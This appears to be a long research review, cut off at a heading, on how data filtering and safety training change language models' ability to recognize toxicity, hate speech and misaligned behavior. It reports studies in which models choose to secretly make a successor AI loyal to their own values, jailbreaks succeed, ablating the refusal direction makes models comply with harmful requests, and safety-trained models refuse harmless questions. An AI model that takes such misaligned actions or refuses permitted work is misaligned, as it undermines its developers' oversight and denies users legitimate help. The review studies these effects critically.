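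In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the training data. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automated toxicity detector. They deleted the documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. For one model, they deleted the least toxic documents instead.

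To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labeled examples from several collections of toxic and harmless text and measured its AUC on new ones. To test production, they gave harmless openings to the models without fine-tuning them and estimated the chance of a toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The table shows the results for C4, a large cleaned sample of web pages.

| Documents deleted | Text kept | AUC, Social Bias Frames | AUC, ToxiGen | AUC, DynaHate round 3 | AUC, DynaHate round 4 | Toxic continuation |
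|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.842 | 41.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.828 | 34.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.821 | 0.756 | 19.8% |

The strictest filter roughly halved the models' toxic writing but also lowered recognition on all four tests. Recognition was measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a detector's threshold, so the drop reflects lost sensitivity rather than a more cautious criterion. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the fall in the last DynaHate round corresponds to a drop in d' from about 1.42 to 0.98. Fine-tuning on labeled examples for 10,000 steps did not make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining.

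Most of the loss was on DynaHate, a collection designed to be hard for classifiers. On the other two collections, even the strictest filter lowered scores by less than 0.02. Differences that small may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 0.019 on a single collection.

The strictest filter also deleted 39% of the text, and a model might get worse at recognizing toxicity because it was trained on less text. Another experiment in the paper filtered C4 for quality instead, keeping only the 46% of text that most resembled books and Wikipedia. Recognition of toxicity rose slightly, so the smaller amount of text is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. But a threshold of 0.3 is very low, and much of what it removes is probably not abusive. The deleted text may include novels with cruel characters and articles about harassment,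 which could teach a model about insults just as well as the insults themselves do.

### Rare concepts and entangled directions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an explanation of why missing examples would hurt recognition. They suggest that when a model has more features than dimensions, the rare features end up sharing directions the most, and they measure this sharing for each feature i by its entanglement:

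E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j

Here v(i) is the direction for feature i, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if that direction is at right angles to every other one, and 1 if another feature lies along the same line. The formula uses the absolute value because exactly opposite directions also interfere with each other.

Suppose the directions for toxicity and for boxing have a dot product of 0.8. A friendly report on a boxing match, with a boxing strength of 1 and no toxicity, will score 0.8 on the toxicity direction. A detector that uses this direction will either flag the report or need a higher threshold, which would make it miss mild insults. Pushing the model away from toxicity would also push it away from boxing.

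Li and colleagues tested the idea on a very small transformer with four layers and only four numbers in its residual stream. The training data came from three random processes, each of which generated sequences from the same four symbols according to its own rules. This gave 12 features to fit into four dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement must be at least

√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) M) ]

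which is 0.43 here. They made one of the three processes rarer than the others and trained ten networks on each mixture. The features of the rare process were more entangled than the rest, which averaged about 0.8. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward that average.

They then trained Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive talk. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each step. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so every model was trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

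The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it judged whether ToxiGen statements were toxic. General ability hardly changed; in a separate comparison with equal amounts of training, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text. On ToxiGen, each model answered "yes" or "no" after seeing four worked examples, without the fine-tuning that Longpre and colleagues had used. This is closer to what the forum company would do. But a single score for yes-or-no answers can improve because the model's threshold for answering "yes" has shifted, so the evidence from inside the models is useful here.

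Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head (a unit that carries information between words) in the model trained without 4chan text and in the one trained with 25%. On ToxiGen texts not used to train the probes, average accuracy was higher in the 4chan-trained model (p = 0.0002). The difference was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points), but that model also had more heads with especially accurate probes. The p-value comes from comparing the heads of two particular models, so it gives little indication of how much the result would vary if the models were retrained.

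They also examined the 50 words closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan text, and about 11 in the model trained with it. These findings all fit the entanglement explanation but don't confirm it, because the Olmo-1B experiments measured how well probes could read toxicity, and a probe can improve for reasons other than a cleaner direction.

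### Easier to detoxify

A model trained on 4chan data writes more toxic text, at least at first. Li and colleagues expected that it would also be easier to correct, partly because of the finding that DPO leaves GPT-2's toxic vectors in place. If later training only bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text, a developer might do better to let the model learn the concept of toxicity clearly and then control it.

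They compared several methods of control, including steering, which shifts the output of 30 chosen attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of ToxiGen texts.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
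| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 10% 4chan text started out more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but ended up less toxic with every method. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text went above about 10%, although steering still left these models less toxic than the C4-only model. Strong steering also helped the 10% model more against automatically optimized jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the C4-only model. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

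Lower entanglement should also reduce the side effects of steering, but the results here are mixed. Strong steering raised the prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.61 in the 10% model but by only 0.28 in the model trained without 4chan text. The 10% model did better only when the two were compared at similar levels of toxicity. Weak steering lowered its toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while the other model needed strong steering to reach 19.8 and had a loss of 2.88.

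These small models were trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens and scored only a little above the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU. A commercial model is trained on far more text, which even after filtering would probably contain enough abuse for the model to form some concept of it. The best share of toxic text could easily be different at that scale, and Li and colleagues say developers should determine it by experiment. They also studied only toxicity, so we can't tell from their results whether training on text about fraud or deception would help a model in the same way.

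### Stories about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered out text about AI, which matters more directly for models that supervise other AI systems. They wanted to know whether reading about misaligned AI, meaning AI that works against its developers' intentions, makes a model more likely to act that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

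Their filter was a blocklist. It deleted any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (a common method of preference training), and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible, and the deleted documents included a news story about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

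The models then chose between two possible actions in each of 4,174 situations. In one situation, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on unfiltered text had only a weak preference for behaving well.

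Adding text worked much better than deleting it. For another model, Tice and colleagues kept the unfiltered data and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a choice like these and takes the aligned action. Many of the documents describe the AI considering the misaligned action and explain why the AI rejects it. On the main questions, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. The documents covered the same situations as those questions, which made the test easier. But on a second set of questions with no matching documents, the rate was 6%, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model and 22% for the filtered one.

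Another model was trained on unfiltered text plus documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. As expected, it did slightly worse than the unfiltered model at first. After all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning and DPO, it did better. The table also includes versions that received the extra documents only late in training.

| Training text | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning and DPO | After |
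|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned examples added in the last tenth of training | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned examples added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation for toxicity may apply here too. Under that explanation, a model that learns early what misaligned behavior is gives later training a clearer target. The late versions fit this less well, because they had also read many examples of misalignment but ended up worse than the unfiltered model. Perhaps the examples have to come early enough to shape how the model represents the concept and leave time for other training to change how it acts.

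There are other reasons for caution. The safety examples were a small share of the fine-tuning data and dealt mostly with toxic text and dangerous requests, so it is unclear how they would have targeted deception or power-seeking. The model's misalignment rate had also dropped sharply much earlier, in the first 2,000 steps of the last tenth of training, while its training data still included misaligned examples. Tice and colleagues could not explain this drop. They trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the surprising result.

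The filtered model's 31% may not reflect ignorance of AI risk. Tice and colleagues call the model "likely ignorant" of the relevant considerations, but they infer this from what the filter removed. They report tests of its choices, its personality and its general abilities, which were about as good as the unfiltered model's, but no test of what it knows about deceptive AI. In later work, O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues did test this kind of knowledge and found that filtering out text on how AI systems might subvert their overseers greatly reduced it, while general knowledge of machine learning remained.

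Choosing an action is also different from recognizing misconduct. A company might use a filtered model to read the logs of other AI systems and report attempts to deceive users. The company could not infer from the model's preference for honest actions that it can spot dishonest ones, especially if the deception takes a form the model has never read about. To find out, someone would have to show filtered and unfiltered models the same logs and count each model's hits and false alarms.

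It is also unclear how long the benefits of such training last. *Alignment Pretraining* found that they survived further fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice and programming data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence in the wider literature as mixed on whether the effects of synthetic documents added late in training survive what developers later do to a model.

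### Dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked best against specialist facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by deleting every one that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. A weaker version ran the flagged documents from the last stage of training through a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless.

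The filtered models did much worse on the WMDP biology questions and no better than guessing on a version that required completing the answer. Abilities outside biology did not suffer. The effect also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic, where filtering text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to guessing.

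Filtered models lack the removed facts but can still use those facts when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the summary of a particular research paper and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Only models that had also gone through circuit-breaking still failed, and even those stopped failing after being fine-tuned on dangerous biology and then given the summary.

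A model with access to a search engine can look up what it never learned, which makes filtering a weaker defense against misuse but is encouraging for detection. A moderator could give a filtered model a written definition of what to look for, perhaps with examples, and the model might apply it. But finding an answer in a summary is much easier than judging a borderline post, and the experiments on toxicity suggest that the ability to judge is harder to supply after training. When Li and colleagues put four examples in the prompt, the model trained without 4chan data still did worse than the one trained with it.

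### Why toxicity and biology differ

Filtering seems to make biological knowledge hard to restore, but it can make toxicity harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. To help with a pathogen, a model needs precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It doesn't need such facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so deleting documents doesn't remove these tendencies, and may remove the understanding the model would need to resist them. This speculation fits their own results and those of Li and colleagues.

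*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) bears more directly on recognition. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Besides deleting whole documents, they tried replacing only the medical words and phrases with placeholders. The largest models trained this way scored near chance on medical exam questions. Asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria.

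Models trained without medical words could still distinguish medical text from other text. Linear probes separated medical words from others only slightly less accurately in these models than in models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions.

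Deleting whole documents gave a much worse result. That model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse but not which questions to refuse. This matters because Longpre, Tice and O'Brien and their respective colleagues all filtered whole documents. Even for the same subject, the choice of what to delete may affect how well a model can later be taught to recognize it.

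Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can learn to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, so unfamiliar medical vocabulary is enough to trigger a refusal. They tested this by using probes to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The filtered models could recognize that a text was about medicine, but had trouble telling one medical field from another. If the models are detecting unfamiliarity, they might also react to any other subject missing from their training data.

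Insults contain much less of this signal because they consist largely of ordinary words. Training text with the insults removed would still include "genius" as praise and "nice work" as thanks, so a model trained on it would learn every word of "Nice work, genius". But the text might never use those words to insult someone who had just made a mistake.

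## Detecting, quoting and portraying harmful behavior after safety training

The company that runs the forum would probably use a finished chat model that has already had safety training, rather than train one from scratch. Such a model can fail as a moderator by flagging harmless posts, declining to label a post, or missing real insults. Safety training could plausibly cause any of these failures. But only missed insults suggest that the model no longer recognizes insults, and even those may just reflect a stricter criterion for what counts as an insult.

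### Flagging too much

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested three chat models on implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt for a group without openly hateful words. They asked Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo whether statements from three collections were hateful, then measured recall and precision. Recall is another name for the hit rate, and precision is the share of flagged statements that really are hateful. Dividing one by the other gives

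recall / precision = statements flagged / statements that are hateful

so a model with higher recall than precision flags more statements than it should.

Llama-2 and Mixtral over-flagged harmless statements in two of the three collections under most wordings of the prompt. On one of them, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20–50%, depending on the wording. The harmless statements in these two collections often mention both a minority group and a sensitive subject, such as "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime. The harmless statements in the third collection lack this combination, and most of the over-flagging disappeared there.

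A model that flags this headline does poorly at telling a report of an attack from an attack, so the problem isn't only a low threshold. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the models before safety training, so they can't show that the training caused the problem. GPT-3.5 had also gone through preference training, yet its precision was only slightly higher than its recall. The wording of the question also mattered. When Llama-2 had to explain its answer, its recall and precision were roughly equal on all three collections.

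How readily a system flags a post also depends on its developer and its prompt. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes gave the same artificial statements to seven moderation systems and found that Mistral's was the most likely to call them hate speech, while GPT-4o was among the more measured. The University of Queensland (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots looked for hateful posts while playing 400 characters with extreme political views. The characters' politics changed the chatbots' precision and recall but not their overall accuracy. A change in the threshold for flagging posts could produce this pattern.

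### Declining to label

Direct measurements of how often models refuse to label a post are hard to find. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect measurement, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to label about 7,800 machine-written texts about various identity groups as hateful, not hateful or not applicable. The model failed to give one of these labels only 29 times, and some of those failures may have been formatting errors rather than refusals.

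Refusals seem to be a bigger problem when the task involves writing. *LLM False Refusal Bias*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's list of model weaknesses, describes models refusing to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. The models tested include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. A forum that wants its AI moderator to suggest a politer version of a post could therefore get refusals that it never gets when asking a yes-or-no question about the post.

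### Missing real cases

GPT-5-mini caught 91.8% of the texts that people had labeled as hateful, and 81.7% of the texts it flagged were hateful. It missed 270 hateful texts and flagged 748 harmless ones. These counts imply a false-alarm rate of about 18%, which gives a d' of about 2.3 and a criterion of about −0.24. The model was therefore slightly too ready to flag texts as hateful, whereas the forum company worries about a model that is too reluctant. GPT-5-mini's accuracy of 86.6% equaled that of TweetHate, a dedicated hate-speech detector.

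Becker and colleagues also tried to make nine models write hateful text, with and without jailbreaks. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced none in 1,836 attempts each. The test did not include GPT-5-mini, so the comparison is between closely related models rather than within one model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training a model not to write hate speech generally makes it bad at spotting hate speech. *Which definition of hate speech does the default behaviour of large language models align with most closely?* also reports that two open chat models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, identified hate speech with high accuracy when the prompt did not define it.

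GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.959 on texts about Christians but only 0.754 on texts about Asian people. A forum company that checked only the overall score could see a good result and miss that some of its users had much worse protection than others.

Poor agreement with human labels doesn't always mean poor recognition either. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldLM*, asked GPT-4 to judge about 1,800 chatbot replies and found that it agreed with the human labels only 65.1% of the time. They read 50 of the disagreements and considered 42% controversial. For example, if a user expresses a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject without challenging it, the reply is safe by a loose standard but unsafe by a strict one. Giving GPT-4 a general description of the safety policy did not improve its accuracy.

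They then fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat, a finished chat model, on about 13,000 labeled replies, some of which came with a rule for deciding controversial cases. Its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 89.3% on their own test set and by 3.9 to 15.5 points on three collections from other sources. Its earlier training had therefore not prevented it from becoming a good detector. But fine-tuning may have taught it new distinctions as well as a new standard, so the improvement doesn't show how much it could already recognize.

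### Comparing restricted and unrestricted models

The most useful experiment would test one model on the same labeled posts before and after safety training. Such comparisons seem to be rare. Laubrock compared base models with their post-trained versions, but the task was recognizing AI-written text.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) come closer to testing this question in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*. They compared how well heavily restricted chat models and "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training, detect explicit and implicit hate speech. The restricted models did better, with a "strict accuracy" of 69.0% against 64.1%. If safety training usually made models unable to recognize hate speech, we would expect the opposite.

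The size of this advantage is uncertain. In their 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% accuracy for the restricted models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones, a gap of 14.6 points. In the later version, the uncensored figure is the same but the gap is only 4.9 points. The researchers caution that their results reflect censorship as companies deploy it, rather than safety training in isolation. The restricted models may be better in other respects. Accuracy also depends on both sensitivity and criterion, so the result doesn't show which differed.

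When Selvaganapathy and Nasim gave the models political characters to play, the characters' politics also swayed the uncensored models' judgments more. Both kinds of model handled irony badly, so the forum company should expect either kind to have trouble with "Nice work, genius", and safety training can't explain all of that trouble.

### Quoting what was said

A model that avoids the words of an insult it has to quote can appear not to know them. This seems to have happened in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (Yang, 2024). Yang trained a simple classifier on the output of NV-Embed-v2, a version of Mistral-7B that turns texts into lists of numbers. The classifier matched human labels 94% of the time. Yang sided with the classifier in 70% of a sample of disagreements, but found that it missed some short posts containing both a racial slur and swear words.

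Yang blames the alignment of the underlying Mistral model, citing as evidence that Mistral's chat version answered "N-word" when asked for the most offensive slur against Black people. But a model can't choose the right euphemism without some idea of the word it replaces, so this answer is a sign of suppression rather than lost knowledge.

This model also probably had little safety training. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, chose the same version of Mistral for an experiment because, as far as they knew, it had none. It gave unsafe replies to 64 of their 113 unsafe prompts. Another possible cause, which Yang mentions, is that the first phase of NV-Embed-v2's own training used search data with very little toxic text. The model would then have missed the slurs because of what it was trained on, much as in the filtering experiments.

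Sanitized wording can cause problems when another program depends on it. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025) tried to improve small classifiers by giving them each item along with a large model's explanation of it. This worked for memes that use propaganda techniques. On hateful memes and toxic comments, the large models often refused to explain the text or replaced the offensive words with milder ones.

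The explanations could be accurate. One meme joked that a talking Muslim doll was too dangerous to operate. GPT-4o understood the joke and explained that it presents Muslims as threatening and feeds a fear of Islam. Its explanation left out only the meme's profanity.

Meguellati and colleagues then asked the models to also list "triggers", the words and themes that made the item offensive. The models put the profanity in these lists. With triggers from Llama 3.1, the hateful-meme classifier's F1 score rose from about 27 (out of 100) with either plain explanations or none to 38.0. Its AUC rose from about 0.59 to 0.63. For toxic comments, the F1 score rose from 21.3 to 25.3, while the AUC barely changed.

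Restored slurs may explain only part of this. The classifier had the original text in every condition, so it didn't need the explanation to supply the offensive words. The triggers for the doll meme also included "Islamophobia" and "Stereotyping", which are the large model's conclusions. Such conclusions could help a classifier even if the list contained no profanity. The forum company could avoid sanitized quotation fairly easily by having ordinary software copy the original post into each report.

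### Arguing against hate speech

Bonaldi and colleagues tested whether guardrails weaken a model's replies to hate speech. They took 227 posts from a white supremacist forum, identified the premises and conclusion of each, and had Mistral write short replies with and without a safety instruction in front of the request. The instruction told the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote fairness and positivity.

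They also varied what the reply should attack: the post's hateful parts, its weakest point, the stereotype behind it, or nothing in particular. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5, giving 285 sets of ratings. One of the four ratings was cogency, which measures how many supporting arguments a reply contains and how sound they are.

| | With safety instruction | Without |
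|---|---|---|
| Cogency, all replies | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Cogency, no particular target | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Cogency, attacking the stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| Automated safety score | 0.989 | 0.985 |

Replies written without the instruction were more cogent (p = 0.017) and about equally safe. In one example, the model with the instruction called a racist post harmful and said that people should strive for a more just society, while the model without it disputed the post's claim about civilization. The instruction hurt the replies most when the model had no particular target, which suggests that it encouraged general disapproval unless the request included something specific to answer.

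The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from one small model, and the p-value of 0.017 narrowly misses 0.0125, the strictest common threshold when comparing four ratings. The guardrail was an instruction rather than safety training, so the result may not carry over to models whose weights have changed.

However, because the experiment used an instruction, the weights were identical in both conditions, and the model had the same knowledge when it wrote the weaker replies. A model can therefore get worse at arguing about hate speech without forgetting anything about it. Anyone who finds that a safety-trained model discusses a subject vaguely should try other instructions before concluding that the training destroyed its knowledge.

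### Playing the villain

Fiction sometimes requires a model to produce behavior that safety training discourages. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters, mostly from novels, divided equally among four moral levels. Each model received a description of the character and the scene, along with an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. Other language models then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

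S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of these ratings, M is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character with two lapses, rated 3 and 1, who speaks four times gets 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
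| 4. Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists. The models apparently had trouble playing selfish characters, and only slightly more trouble playing malicious ones. Neither addressing the model as the character nor letting it reason before answering changed the pattern.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, partly because negative traits had the largest average penalty, at 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the most heavily penalized negative traits were hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), all of which conflict with training a model to be honest and helpful.

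But some of their other figures fit this explanation badly. Loyalty had a penalty of 3.43 among moral paragons, more than cruelty had among villains (3.33), and it isn't obvious why safety training would make a model worse at playing loyal characters. Villains may also simply be harder to write, since a manipulative character has to say one thing while wanting another. A base model without safety training might show the same decline, but they did not test one.

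Among 18 models, general ability, as measured by Arena scores, did not predict skill at playing villains. Arena is a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first for playing villains and tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena and ranked fourteenth for playing villains. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.02, which is essentially zero. All 18 models were strong, though, and a comparison that included weak ones might well find a relationship.

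They also argue that models known for strict safety training were affected most. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results offer some support for this, since its score fell by 0.81 between flawed but good characters and villains, against 0.52 for the average model. But between flawed but good characters and egoists, where models had the most trouble, Qwen3-Max fell the most, by 0.65, while Grok 4 fell by 0.56 and Sonnet by only 0.48. It is hard to say how much of these drops is due to safety training without comparing versions of the same model that differ only in that training.

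### Does a bad performance show poor understanding?

Yi and colleagues suggest that the models' failure to simulate negative behavior reflects a limited understanding of social dynamics and psychology. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they scored only how well a performance fit its character. A model may understand a manipulator well and still avoid writing convincing manipulation.

Their main example is a scene from a fantasy series in which Maeve, a cunning queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults the king and Erawan threatens to send her back in pieces. Opus may have been unable to work out how a subtle manipulator would behave, or it may have known but avoided deceptive dialogue and substituted open hostility. It wasn't avoiding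 everything unpleasant, since it wrote threats of violence.

The study's method provides some evidence that language models understand such characters. The models that graded the performances wrote that Maeve's snarling undermined her controlled manner and that giving away valuable information was inconsistent with her manipulative nature. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had assigned every character's traits and moral level beforehand, although it scored only 2.75 when playing villains. This evidence is limited because the graders were given the character descriptions and many of the characters are famous, but recognizing that a performance isn't manipulative enough still takes some understanding of manipulation.

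A simple, direct test would be to show Opus both versions of the scene, without saying who wrote them, and ask which Maeve is more manipulative and what she is trying to achieve. If Opus chose GLM's version and explained the queen's tactics correctly, its own poor performance would reflect what it was willing or able to write. If it saw no difference, the worry about its understanding would be much more serious. This test is also closer to what the forum company needs, since a moderator has to notice manipulation in other people's messages but never has to write any.

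### Needless refusals in different languages

What a safety-trained model will discuss can also depend on the language of the request. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open chat models with versions that had lost their refusal direction, using the ablation method of Arditi and colleagues. They asked both versions questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language as

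cost = share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins

Two equally good models would each win some comparisons, so a cost above zero doesn't by itself mean that safety training did harm. The differences between languages are more informative. The cost was higher in the other languages than in English for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, while the differences were smaller for Llama-3.3-70B.

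Needless refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the two easier sets, the original models refused only slightly more often than the edited ones, yet judges tended to prefer the edited models' answers. When both models answered, judges most often preferred one answer because it was more practical or more comprehensive. Counting only refusals would miss this kind of loss, as in Frank's study of censorship.

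Removing one direction brought the fuller answers back, so they had been suppressed. For the same question, the suppression was stronger in some languages than in others.

Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, with a helpfulness penalty of 57.4% in English and smaller penalties in the other languages. Safety training had also done less to stop harmful answers in those other languages, so the model was more helpful in them mainly because its safeguards often failed to engage. A forum company that sees few needless refusals in Thai should therefore check whether dangerous requests in Thai trigger the safeguards at all.

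Deleting the refusal direction isn't quite the same as undoing safety training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from the same base model. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One then received 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety examples lowered performance by 57.9% in English and by an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This agrees with the pattern in the larger Qwen3 model, where English safety data had mostly affected answers in English.

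Yoon and colleagues compared only how helpfully the two models answered questions. Because the models differ only in whether part of their training data was about safety, they would also suit a test of how safety training affects moderation.

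## Self-reports: what models say about themselves after training

Besides showing its moderator model other people's posts, the forum company could ask the model about itself, such as whether it tends to turn rude when provoked. A reliable answer would save a lot of testing, but training can change how a model describes itself without changing its behavior, or vice versa.

Some self-reports are easier to check than others. There is no agreed test for whether a model is conscious, so when researchers ask a model if it is, they can only study how its answer varies and what else varies with it. If they alter a model's internal states, they know the right answer when they ask the model whether something has changed. They can also compare a model's claim to be harmless with what it writes.

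### Denying a mind

Developers often train chat models not to claim consciousness or feelings, because such claims can feed delusions in some users and lead others to trust a chatbot too much. In people, thinking about one's own mind is closely related to thinking about other people's, so this training might also affect how models think about other minds. Kim, Street and colleagues looked for such effects in three small chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026). Their follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (July 2026), revised the figures and added more experiments.

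They compared each model with a copy from which they had ablated the refusal direction. Both versions rated, from 0 to 10, how far the model was conscious, sentient, an agent and a person, and whether it had a soul. They also answered questions about other things, such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions, a car has free will or the ocean has consciousness. The models answered each question 100 times, and 500 people in the United States had answered most of the same questions in 2023. The July figures are:

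| Mind attributed to | Chat models | Refusal direction ablated | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans, trees and the like | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | – |

Ablation more than doubled the models' ratings of themselves. It raised all the other ratings too, although the small rise for humans was not statistically significant. Average belief in ghosts, vampires and other supernatural things rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models deny having minds and underrate the minds of animals. The effect on animals would be an unintended result of the training.

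However, ablation also raised the ratings of television sets and mountains. People rated animals 4.4 points higher than technology, compared with a gap of 2.2 points in the chat models and 1.9 in the ablated ones. Ablation therefore brought the rating of animals closer to the human average without making the models any better at distinguishing animals from technology. This looks more like a general increase in the models' tendency to attribute minds to things than the recovery of a lost understanding of animals.

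The models behind these averages also differed widely. Before ablation, Llama-3-8B rated animals at 6.23, almost exactly the human average, and chatbots at 5.65, more than twice the human average. The two Gemma models rated animals at about 3 and chatbots below 1. Gemma-2-2B's rating of its own consciousness rose from 1.6 to 7.6, which accounts for about three quarters of the total rise in self-ratings. Ablation made Gemma-2-9B comply with most harmful requests but barely changed its self-rating, from 0.00 to 0.15, so the refusal direction isn't the main reason that model denies being conscious.

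### Reasoning about other people's minds

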